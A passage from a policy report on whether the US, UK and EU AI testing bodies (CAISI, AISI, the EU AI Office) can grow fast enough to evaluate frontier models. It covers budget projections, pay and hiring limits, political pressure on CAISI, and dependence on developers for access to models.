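| AISI staff, 3.5 years | testing every model | 0.3–2.1 | 1.8–8.1 | no | low | yes |
| AISI staff, 3.5 years | continuous supervision | 1.7–3.6 | 6.7–13.4 | no | no | low |

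If CAISI has to wait for the normal budget cycle, even doubling every year, which would be extraordinary for a federal office, would not get it to awareness within three years. With an emergency lead time of half a year, it would reach awareness in 1.9 to 2.7 years but would still need at least 3.1 years to be able to test every frontier model.

Solving the formula for doubling time shows how fast CAISI would have to grow to meet a given deadline. To have $84 million of working capacity by January 2030, it would have to double every four months after a normal lead time, or every ten months after an emergency one. To have it by January 2028, it would have to double every two months after an emergency lead time, and a normal lead time would leave no time for growth. To have it by January 2037, doubling every two and a half years would be enough.

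These results cover only staff and money, so a "yes" in the supervision rows does not mean a body would have the legal powers it needs.

### Which input matters most

In the base case, CAISI takes 5.1 years to grow from $10 million to $84 million, assuming yearly doubling and a two-year lead time. Each row of the next table changes only one input.

| Input | Base case | Changed to | Years needed |
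| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting budget | $10m | $15m | 4.5 |
| Target | $84m | $42m | 4.1 |
| Target | $84m | $168m | 6.1 |
| Lead time | 2 years | 6 months | 3.6 |
| Doubling time | 1 year | 6 months | 3.5 |
| Doubling time | 1 year | 2 years | 8.1 |
| Doubling time | 1 year | flat budget | never |
| Computing bill for tests | constant | grows 70% a year | 6.9 |
| Computing bill for tests | constant | grows 190% a year | never |

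The answer depends most on the doubling time. If growth is fast, an error in the starting figure or the target matters little, because being wrong by a factor of two shifts the answer by only one doubling time. Matching Britain's share of government spending would take $850 million a year, ten times IFP's target. Raising the target to that level adds 3.3 years if doubling takes one year, and nearly 12 if it takes three and a half.

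The last two lines use the earlier estimate of how fast the computing bill for the hardest tests could grow. Computing makes up only about $5.7 million of IFP's $84 million, so its growth barely changes the total at first. At 70% annual growth, the total requirement is about $300 million by the time CAISI catches up. At 190%, computing alone passes $1 billion within five years. A testing body would not pay that much, and would instead run shorter tests and miss more.

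For the one-year and three-year windows, lead time matters almost as much as doubling time. A two-year wait rules out the one-year window and leaves time for only one doubling in the three-year window. A government that expects transformative AI by 2030 would gain more from having its first new evaluators start work 18 months sooner than from settling whether the right budget is $84 million or $168 million.

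### Why the projection is weak

The British staff trend rests on two points, more than 30 technical staff in May 2024 and about 100 two years later. An exponential curve and a straight line both fit two points perfectly. On a straight line, AISI adds about 35 people a year, so it would take nine years to grow from 100 to 420 and more than 30 years to reach 1,200. On the exponential curve, it would reach 420 in less than three years. The straight line may be the better guide now that AISI has filled most of the posts it could already afford.

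Budgets also move in steps. A projection based on the DSIT plan in October 2025 would have shown no growth until 2030, but within a year one announcement raised the expected budget by two-thirds. If AISI's staff grows in proportion, it will have about 167 people once the new recruits are trained. That could happen by November 2027, which would meet the low estimate for testing every model within the one-year window and would be faster than either smooth curve in the table. Growth would then stop, and AISI would never reach the 320 people needed for continuous supervision unless ministers fund further growth in the 2027 spending review.

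The American choices look much the same. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, approved in committee in June, that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money. If it provided the full amount, the budget would double once and then stay flat for six years, below the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal version of the centre needs. The president's request of $27 million would slightly exceed that figure.

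A single decision could also close the whole gap. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, proposed raising the figure to $100 million and then withdrew his amendment. IFP points to a route that needs no new appropriation, since NIST's leaders can move roughly 70% of the agency's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion. Raising CAISI's funding to $84 million would take about a tenth of that flexible money. After such a decision, the time needed would shrink to the lead time plus the time it takes to hire about 160 people, regardless of the doubling time.

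Spending is also a poor measure of competence. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and may not match what departments actually spend. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings. If the order existed, it was incomplete or didn't last, because NIST published CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 less than three weeks later. But such an order could remove much of a testing body's public value without changing its budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that even with AISI's funding, CAISI might lack the power to do its job because its responsibilities aren't written into law.

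The target itself is uncertain. Obernolte, who had just proposed five times the figure in his own bill, told the committee that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". Each new danger that models turn out to pose also adds work that the $84 million does not cover.

### Comparing capacity with the growth of AI ability

A government could double its capacity on schedule and still fall behind if models improve faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how quickly models are improving at choosing experiments and learning from the results, a skill that drives AI progress. It tested 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, on eight AI research problems. Each model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts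 attempted each problem under the same limits, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares the chip time that an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3. Among frontier models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months).

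The same experiments gave a much slower rate when Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models' final scores with the expert's, ignoring how much chip time each model used. On that measure, the doubling time was 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Both results can be true because, when further progress on a problem is slow, a slightly better researcher reaches a given score far sooner but finishes only slightly ahead.

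At its past rate of doubling every 15 months, AISI's staff grows 1.7-fold in a year. That nearly keeps pace with final scores, which grow 1.8-fold, but falls far short of the compute multiplier, which grows 16-fold. CAISI's budget doesn't grow, so CAISI falls behind on both measures.

Still, a model that designs experiments 16 times as efficiently does not need 16 times as many testers. Whether AISI keeps up depends on how much the requirement rises each time the models' ability doubles, which TasteVal was not designed to measure. The compute multiplier doubles five times in the time AISI's staff doubles once, so AISI keeps up only if each doubling raises the requirement by less than 15% (1.15 multiplied by itself five times is about 2). If ability is measured by final scores instead, the requirement could almost double each time without AISI falling behind. A slow-growing body therefore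 has little margin if the compute multiplier is the relevant measure, but the comparison can't show which measure is relevant.

The faster trend also covers only about three doublings, from December 2025 to September 2026, on problems that a computer could score quickly and that fit on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested both fell by about half. Because the proportions were similar, this isn't evidence that progress is slower on messier work, though a test of two models on four problems could easily miss a difference. None of the 540 final submissions classified for their study contained a component new to the research literature. The trend may slow if further progress depends on original ideas, but it could speed up if companies start training models specifically for this skill, which they may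 not yet be doing.

Faster AI research would also shorten the time left. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, assuming that the parts of research judgement they hadn't measured improve equally fast. The median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. If Congress began doubling CAISI's budget under normal procedures in January 2027, the centre would have nearly three times its present capacity by mid-2030, but in late 2028 its first new recruits would still be working on their first evaluation.

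## Hiring: how far pay, skills and training time limit growth

These projections assume that a government with money for evaluators can find them and put them to work. AISI's record partly supports this assumption. The institute roughly tripled its technical staff in two years while paying far less than AI developers do. Low pay affects who joins and how long they stay, but it hasn't stopped AISI from growing. Growth is limited more by how many newcomers experienced evaluators can train at once, particularly at a body as small as CAISI.

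### Public pay and developers' pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays most of its technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an open advert for researchers. At the top level, about half of that is ordinary civil service salary and half is a "technical allowance". AISI also pays about £21,600 into the employee's pension. The £145,000 figure is about $194,000, nearly the same as the $195,200 paid in 2025 at the top step of GS-15, the highest grade on the general US federal pay scale.

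Anthropic prints salaries in its adverts, so it is the easiest developer to compare.

| Post | Pay per year |
| --- | --- |
| AISI, technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 |
| AISI, director | £100,000–£162,500 |
| AISI's parent department, director general for AI | up to £174,000 |
| Anthropic, safety research engineer in London | £250,000–£270,000, plus equity |
| CAISI, top of GS-15 | $195,200 |
| Anthropic, fellow (trainee researcher) | about $200,000, annualised |
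| Anthropic, resident (senior person new to AI) | $350,000–$500,000, annualised |

Anthropic wanted the London engineer to run experiments on the risks of powerful AI systems, which is close to what many AISI researchers do, and offered a base salary 1.7 to 1.9 times AISI's maximum. Equity can make the gap much wider. The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a £10,000 stake from the start of 2023 would be worth £2.25 million, before accounting for dilution from new investors' shares. Someone joining today can't count on a similar gain.

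Even Anthropic's fellows, who are trainees, are paid $3,850 a week, slightly more than CAISI can pay an experienced evaluator on the general scale. Anthropic's residency programme, for professors, founders and senior engineers, pays roughly two to two and a half times the GS-15 maximum and doesn't require a background in machine learning.

Inflation has also been eroding the value of AISI's maximum pay. A 2025 advert, reposted by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, gives the same £145,000 maximum. Since then, AISI has raised the salary part by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount.

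Matching developers' base pay would be affordable. Raising 50 senior people from £145,000 to £260,000 would cost about £6 million a year before employer taxes, around 15% of the extra £40 million a year that AISI will probably get. The obstacle is the civil service hierarchy. DSIT offered up to £174,000 for the director general who oversees AI policy, and ministers would have to defend paying dozens of researchers far more than that. In the US, IFP suggests hiring CAISI's senior researchers through special posts for scientists or through the "excepted service", which is outside the normal federal hiring rules. The special posts paid at most $225,700 in 2025, so they close only a small part of the gap.

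### The pool of people who can do the work

Britain has 12,500 jobs in AI assurance (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). But assurance covers everything from model evaluation to verification technology, and the paper's examples include a think tank. Few of the people in these jobs can build a test of whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

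A rough count by employer suggests that 500 to 1,200 people do this work worldwide. AISI, CAISI and the EU evaluation unit have about 150 to 170 relevant staff between them, and the smaller institutes may add 50 to 100. Specialist nonprofits and companies such as METR and Apollo Research might employ another 150 to 300. Eight leading developers would add 160 to 600 if each has 20 to 75 people on this work. The figures for developers and nonprofits are guesses, and the total could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

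Those people can choose among many employers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like AISI in ten other countries, and they expect growing competition from public bodies and American nonprofits. One government that tested every frontier model would need about 360 technical staff on the high estimate, or between 30% and 72% of the pool. Three such governments would need nearly all of it. If existing evaluators were the only people who could do this work, the size of the pool would limit how far state capacity could grow.

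AISI also recruits people who aren't already evaluators. Its recent senior hires include software engineers, a data scientist and a security chief. Anthropic's residency aims to prepare people from other technical fields for full-time AI research in six weeks to six months. More than 80% of Anthropic's earlier fellows produced papers, although it chose them carefully and gave them mentors. A government could probably turn good engineers into useful evaluators within a year, so the wider pool of candidates includes tens of thousands of people.

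Weapons expertise is much scarcer, since a six-month course can't replace years of work with dangerous pathogens. AISI can consider applicants of any nationality for many technical posts, but its chemical and biological researchers need Britain's highest clearance, which is largely restricted to UK nationals, according to an advert reposted by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*. AI developers want the same experts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that Anthropic was recruiting analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build a weapon. The supply of these specialists seems limited, and more money would mostly move them from one employer to another.

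Vacancies at the AI Security Institute (AISI) don't suggest a general shortage of candidates. In October 2026 it listed only eight openings, and at least four of them were general invitations to express interest. An institute that had money but lacked candidates would probably list more. This is weak evidence, though, because AISI also has a team that approaches people directly.

### How fast a team can absorb newcomers

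The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm's existing managers limit how fast it can grow, but not how large it can eventually become. New managers need experience inside the firm before they are fully useful, and gaining it takes up existing managers' time. According to *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, a firm that keeps growing fast becomes inefficient, so a firm with foresight follows a burst of growth with a slower period. Research on companies supports the effect, but the evidence isn't robust, and its strength varies with the type of expansion.

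Software engineers know a similar idea as Brooks's law. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers need training and a larger team spends more time on coordination. Doubling a team from 6 people to 12 raises the number of pairs who may need to talk from 15 to 66. A testing body can avoid some of this coordination by creating separate teams for hacking and biology, but each new team still needs someone experienced to lead it.

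Suppose a newcomer trains for six months, during which they do a fifth of an experienced evaluator's work and take up half of one experienced colleague's time. A team of 30 experienced people does 30 units of work. If it takes on ten newcomers, it loses 5 units to training and gains 2, so 40 people do 27 units and output per head falls by about a third. Once training ends, the 40 people do 40 units.

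The next table applies these assumptions to CAISI. Staff grows from 22 people, the most CAISI's appropriation is likely to support, to 185, the number in IFP's fully equipped version of the agency. In this scenario, money is unlimited, nobody leaves, and each group of newcomers starts training the next as soon as its own training ends.

| Newcomers per three experienced staff | Output during training | Time to reach 185, six months' training | Time to reach 185, three months' training |
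| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 3.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 2 | 80% | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 3 | 70% | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |

Output here is relative to what the experienced staff would produce without any newcomers. The first row seems the most realistic, because a person with six months' experience is rarely a good teacher. At that rate, CAISI would not be fully working within three years even if Congress gave it all $84 million tomorrow. CAISI could grow faster by hiring a complete team that already knows how to work together from a nonprofit, but the nonprofit would then do less testing.

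AISI has more people to do the training. *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advert under its old name, the AI Safety Institute, gives a total of around 250 staff in early 2026. This suggests that The New York Times's figure of roughly 100 covered only technical staff. The total of 250 is within the 120 to 420 people needed to test every frontier model. But many of them work on policy, operations or research, so the number of technical staff is still the better measure of AISI's ability to test and train.

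If AISI uses its extra money to add 67 evaluators to its 100, and they all start in mid-June 2027, its output falls to about 80% of the previous level during training. If training takes three months, AISI makes up the lost work by mid-October. If it takes six, training ends in mid-December, and AISI does less testing in 2027 than if it had hired nobody. Whether a large expansion helps at all within the one-year window therefore depends on how long training takes, although over three years the lost work is trivial.

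### Short contracts and moves to developers

The best public evidence on turnover at AISI is the length of its contracts. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 senior appointments at the institute between April and October 2025, all temporary and approved for 24 months. They will start to expire around April 2027, when AISI will want experienced people to train its new recruits. The institute may extend some of these contracts or offer permanent jobs.

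Short stays greatly increase the number of people the institute must hire. If 100 staff stay for two years on average, it has to recruit 50 people a year to remain the same size. To grow by 35 a year, as it has recently, it would need to recruit 85. If the average stay were four years, it would need 60.

AISI's leadership has already changed considerably. Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, although the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows that she kept an advisory role. The institute's *Director AISI* advertised for a director in June, and Henry de Zoete had the job by November. These changes do not amount to a drain of staff to AI developers. The clearest move of that kind was in the US, where Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI,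 later joined Anthropic.

Staff moves between government and AI developers create conflicts of interest in both directions. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a choice he called "expensive" in The New York Times. Selling shares doesn't remove the conflict created by a possible future job. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to go easy on its models, and may do so without meaning to. Someone who has just left a developer may know its weak points better than anyone, but may also share its assumptions about what is safe.

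Departments can set conditions when officials leave. DSIT (2026) published the case of a senior AI official, not from AISI, who left on 31 March and joined the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, on 13 April. Until he left, he had to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve his new employer. Thirteen days would be a short gap for an evaluator moving to a company whose models he had just tested. But a ban of a year or two would put off the people AISI relies on, who often see government as a "tour of duty" between jobs in industry. Keeping former employees off tests of their old company's models is less of a burden, at least while a testing body covers several developers. The Civil Service Commission published a review of these rules on 17 November 2026 and recommended ways to modernise them.

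### Routes that widen the supply

The best argument against a talent ceiling is that the AI Security Institute (AISI) recruited people governments normally can't get. Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI. According to AISI, two of its research leaders, Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The New York Times reports that many staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars.

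Special hiring rules helped AISI recruit. Recruits in this field normally go from application to first day in a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), so the commission let AISI fill certain types of role without the usual open competition or asking permission for each person. The 15 senior appointments came through this route, which suggests about 30 a year, although the published list omits some names.

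The table gives rough estimates of how many evaluators each route could add to a body of AISI's size, before subtracting departures. Except in the first row, the estimates are based more on judgement than on data.

| Route | After one year | After three years | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-year senior appointments | 30 | 60 | contracts end after 24 months |
| Secondments and borrowed staff | 5–15 | 10–20 | employers want them back |
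| Fellowships | 0–10 | 20–40 | mentors' time |
| Pay above the normal ceiling | 5–10 | 15–30 | political approval |
| Contractors | 10–20 | 20–50 | clearance and access to models |
| Grants | 0 | 0 | outsiders rarely get unreleased models |

Secondments are quick but add few people. IFP describes borrowed staff and similar stopgaps as too little even for its limited version of CAISI. DSIT's fellowship places outside experts part-time in policy teams, so it adds advice but no testers. The fellowship row assumes a programme closer to Anthropic's, with 40 fellows a year, a third of whom stay. In the US, the EPIC Act would create a foundation that could pay for such fellowships with private money, but Congress has not passed it.

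Three grant schemes enabled more than £34 million of research funding in 2025, according to *Grants Manager*, another job advert from the AI Security Institute (AISI). At £250,000 per researcher, that would support about 136 people for a year, more than AISI has on its own technical staff. Grant-funded researchers can develop better testing methods, which AISI's evaluators can then use on models that outsiders never see.

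The other routes together add 50 to 85 people in the first year and 125 to 200 over three. With one newcomer for every three experienced staff, AISI could train about 78 in a year, slightly fewer than the upper estimate. Over three years money becomes the tighter limit, because the extra £40 million a year pays for only about 60 more technical staff at AISI's present spending per head. Training limits CAISI for longer. Starting from 22 people and training at the same rate, it would have 39 after one year and 124 after three, however much money Congress provided.

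## Politics: how governments cut, redirect or protect AI bodies

Between April and November 2026, CAISI lost two directors, cut back its public reports and began answering informally to the White House. American officials became much more worried about AI in the same months, so rising concern doesn't automatically strengthen a testing body. AISI kept its funding under three prime ministers, and the EU's AI Office got its enforcement powers on schedule although several governments wanted looser rules. Over three years, politics limits CAISI more than money or talent does, but over one year the time needed to train new staff matters almost as much as politics.

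### A new name and mandate in 2025

CAISI began as part of President Biden's AI policy, which made it politically vulnerable when Trump returned to office in January 2025. On his first day, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. When Lutnick renamed the institute in June, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

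The centre's work changed less than the language used to describe it. It kept testing models under its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Action Plan gave it new tasks, several about Chinese models. Dropping the word "safety" probably helped the centre survive under officials who associated it with regulation.

### Two directors in three months

Early in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, still became CAISI's director in April, but he held the post for just four days.

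MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising where he had worked. Mitchell's article describes a change of plan, and a correction withdraws its earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI, so he may have kept another job there. Either way, the episode makes hiring harder, because many people who can test frontier models learned to do it at a developer, and candidates from other companies may now wonder whether a past employer will count against them.

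Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department said his appointment was always temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Almost 16 weeks later, ABC News reported that CAISI still had no permanent director. Agencies were preparing their fiscal 2028 budget requests in those months, so CAISI had no full-time director when it most needed one to argue for more money.

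### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June. CAISI would go on testing models and working with other agencies. The article, which Gizmodo summarises, relied on unnamed sources. The White House's statement to the Journal, as Gizmodo quotes it, praised the many agencies contributing to Trump's AI policy and did not deny the report.

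Later evidence mostly supports the story. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish its research. His letter, *CAISI Letter* (2026), adds no independent confirmation, because a footnote cites the Journal's article. A November story by the Associated Press, carried by ABC News, provides better support. It reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

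"Stopped" is too strong, though, because NIST published the assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, and Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, cites a joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by CAISI and AISI from the same month. Part of Khanna's complaint is that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer cover whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". Most likely, officials ordered a general pause and then allowed some reports on Chinese models' hacking abilities.

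Officials had a plausible reason for caution, since detailed findings about hacking or biological weapons could help an attacker. But AISI publishes findings on the same dangers and can leave out the sensitive details. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking CAISI's methods and gives Congress less evidence to judge whether the centre deserves a larger budget.

### Other agencies take over the decisions

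The June order made the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responsible for developing classified cyber tests. Gizmodo reports that some officials thought CAISI was already doing this work. Senator Budd's office published his view that the NSA had "world-class" expertise and should work with CAISI. If the two worked together, American capacity could grow even if CAISI itself did not.

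Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reports that nearly 1,000 CISA employees, almost a third of its staff, had left or lost their jobs since Trump took office. The agency's acting director planned to hire 300. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in its critique *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that such cuts undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

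CAISI also had little influence on the most forceful American intervention so far, the June ban on foreigners using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that officials briefed Fall on its abilities. But the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI czar David Sacks. More testers would not have changed that, because nobody had to consider their results.

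In August, five Democratic senators objected to this way of making decisions. They wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) that officials first kept the security concern behind the ban secret and later called it a narrow jailbreak finding. They asked which agencies decide on restrictions, what role CAISI has and how a company can appeal. They argued that a predictable process requires legislation.

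The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework that month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents, despite an agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the testing the framework leaves to CAISI.

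### The second renaming and the move towards the White House

The centre was renamed a second time after Trump's September order on the use of the term "super intelligence" in agencies' official communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Some agencies were still using "AI" in early December, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's list of tasks for CAISI is almost word for word the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

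The change in who directs the centre matters more. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Neither account describes a formal transfer out of the Commerce Department.

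Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The halt to publication makes this fear more credible, because Cairncross helped order it and would now be one of the centre's supervisors.

Others think the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to AI decisions because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. That is believable, since the decisions in June largely bypassed CAISI. A testing body can also work closely with a head of government and still publish, as Britain's has. The chair of AISI's predecessor reported directly to the prime minister, and Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer.

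More evidence so far supports the first reading, since the Associated Press found no permanent director and no larger budget, but the arrangement was only weeks old. The president's budget request in February 2027 will be an early test of the second reading. A critical public report on a new American model would be good evidence against the first.

### What Congress has done

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish or repurpose the centre, but companies could still ignore its findings.

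The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Roll Call reports that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit and then withdrew the amendment. Transformer attributes the bill's low funding, $20 million a year, to a House rule that keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy.

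The centre was still using its executive-branch name in November, which suggests the bill had not become law. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license independent auditors. Obernolte wrote it with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, but most Democrats disliked how broadly it would override state AI laws.

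Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *THE REPORT* (Bardella, 2026). The unanimous committee vote suggests that a bill to secure CAISI's position could survive the change of control. From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas, whereas in August Khanna could only send questions. But they can't make the administration rely on CAISI's results, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

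CAISI has supporters. OpenAI called for the government to strengthen it in early June, days before the reported halt, and the Associated Press says the company wanted more money for it. OpenAI may prefer one competent federal tester to sudden restrictions and differing state laws. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to run CAISI. With Budd and the committee that voted, these supporters form an unusually broad coalition, but by early November they had not secured a larger appropriation or a permanent director.

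### How AISI survived changes of government

The British institute had no statute to protect it either. Sunak's Conservative government created it, and Labour won the election eight months later. In August 2024 the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, but it kept the institute. When it changed the name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

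Keir Starmer's government then gave AISI a multi-year settlement, although the yearly amount was due to fall slightly. Andy Burnham's government added the £120 million in October 2026. AISI's usefulness to the security services probably helped. Transformer reports that AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and that its interim director from September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Ministers could also point to AISI's results. According to Transformer, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

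British governments have been much less willing to give AISI legal powers. Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the companies developing the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government called the bill the wrong approach. AISI's lack of power may have protected it, because companies have little reason to lobby against a body that can't stop a release.

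### Pressure on the EU's rules

The EU's AI Office has such powers, and the rules it enforces have attracted more opposition. During negotiations over the AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models, but the final act kept the binding rules. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the act, and the Commission refused.

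Four months later, the Commission partly gave way. After France and Germany called for a delay, it proposed a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The package would postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, by up to 16 months. It kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

The same package would make the AI Office responsible for supervising many products that companies build on their own general-purpose models. That would increase its authority but also give its small staff more work. National governments can also weaken enforcement by failing to act. Many missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that supervise most other AI products.

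Political pressure could also affect how forcefully the AI Office uses its powers. The Office is part of the European Commission, which has to negotiate with the governments that want lighter rules and with the US government, which dislikes European regulation of American companies. The Commission could open fewer cases even if the law stayed the same.

### What helped these bodies survive

| Body | Legal basis | Funding | What politicians changed | What continued |
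| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | executive decision | yearly appropriation | name twice, leadership, publication | testing and its appropriation |
| AISI | executive decision | multi-year plan | name, range of subjects | testing, publication and most funding |
| EU AI Office | EU law | Commission budget | proposed delays to other AI rules | powers over general-purpose models |

A statute gives the strongest protection, because politicians who want to change it have to negotiate in public. A body can do without one, as AISI has, if it has several years of funding, a task that successive governments value, and published results that ministers can cite. AISI and CAISI both adapted to new leaders by emphasising security. Bipartisan support and the backing of a leading developer did not protect CAISI's leadership or its freedom to publish. These patterns are suggestive at best, because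 they come from only three bodies, none of which a government has abolished.

### Whether politics sets the ceiling

The claim that politics matters more than money is partly circular, because legislatures decide budgets. It is more useful as a claim about willingness, where the test is whether the government could afford and staff a larger body if its leaders wanted one. IFP's figure of $84 million for a fully equipped CAISI is about 0.001% of federal spending, so the US can clearly afford it.

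Rough estimates of hiring and training suggest that political support limits CAISI more than talent does. Its appropriation supports at most 22 people, whereas with unlimited money it would have 39 after one year and 124 after three. The lack of political support therefore leaves it with about 17 fewer people after one year and about 100 fewer after three. Even with full support, it would take about three years to reach 120 people, the low estimate of the staff needed to test every frontier model.

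Political swings also slow growth that has already started. Suppose Congress agreed to double CAISI's budget every year, but a dispute stopped growth in one year out of three. The average doubling time would rise from 1 year to 1.5 years, and reaching $84 million would take 6.6 years instead of 5.1, including the two-year lead time. A dispute that also drove out experienced staff would delay growth further, because experienced staff train the newcomers.

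The claim fits the other two bodies less well. At AISI, politics limits legal powers more than staff numbers, and the AI Office is short of evaluators rather than powers. In the US, politics currently limits both the size of the testing body and officials' use of its findings.

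## Access: how far governments depend on AI developers

A government evaluator needs five things from an AI developer: early access to models, versions without safeguards, information about training and internal use, incident reports, and the computing power to run the models. A developer can refuse all five in Britain and nearly all of them in the US. The EU can demand most of them by law but has barely started to. Governments can pay for computing power that developers don't provide for free, and money can also weaken some of the developers' reasons for refusing, but the rest depends on the developers' goodwill unless a law requires it.

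### Early models and versions without safeguards

The best closed models run only on servers that the developer controls, so nobody can test one early without the developer's consent. The developer's own government can also try to block access, as the White House reportedly did when it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI.

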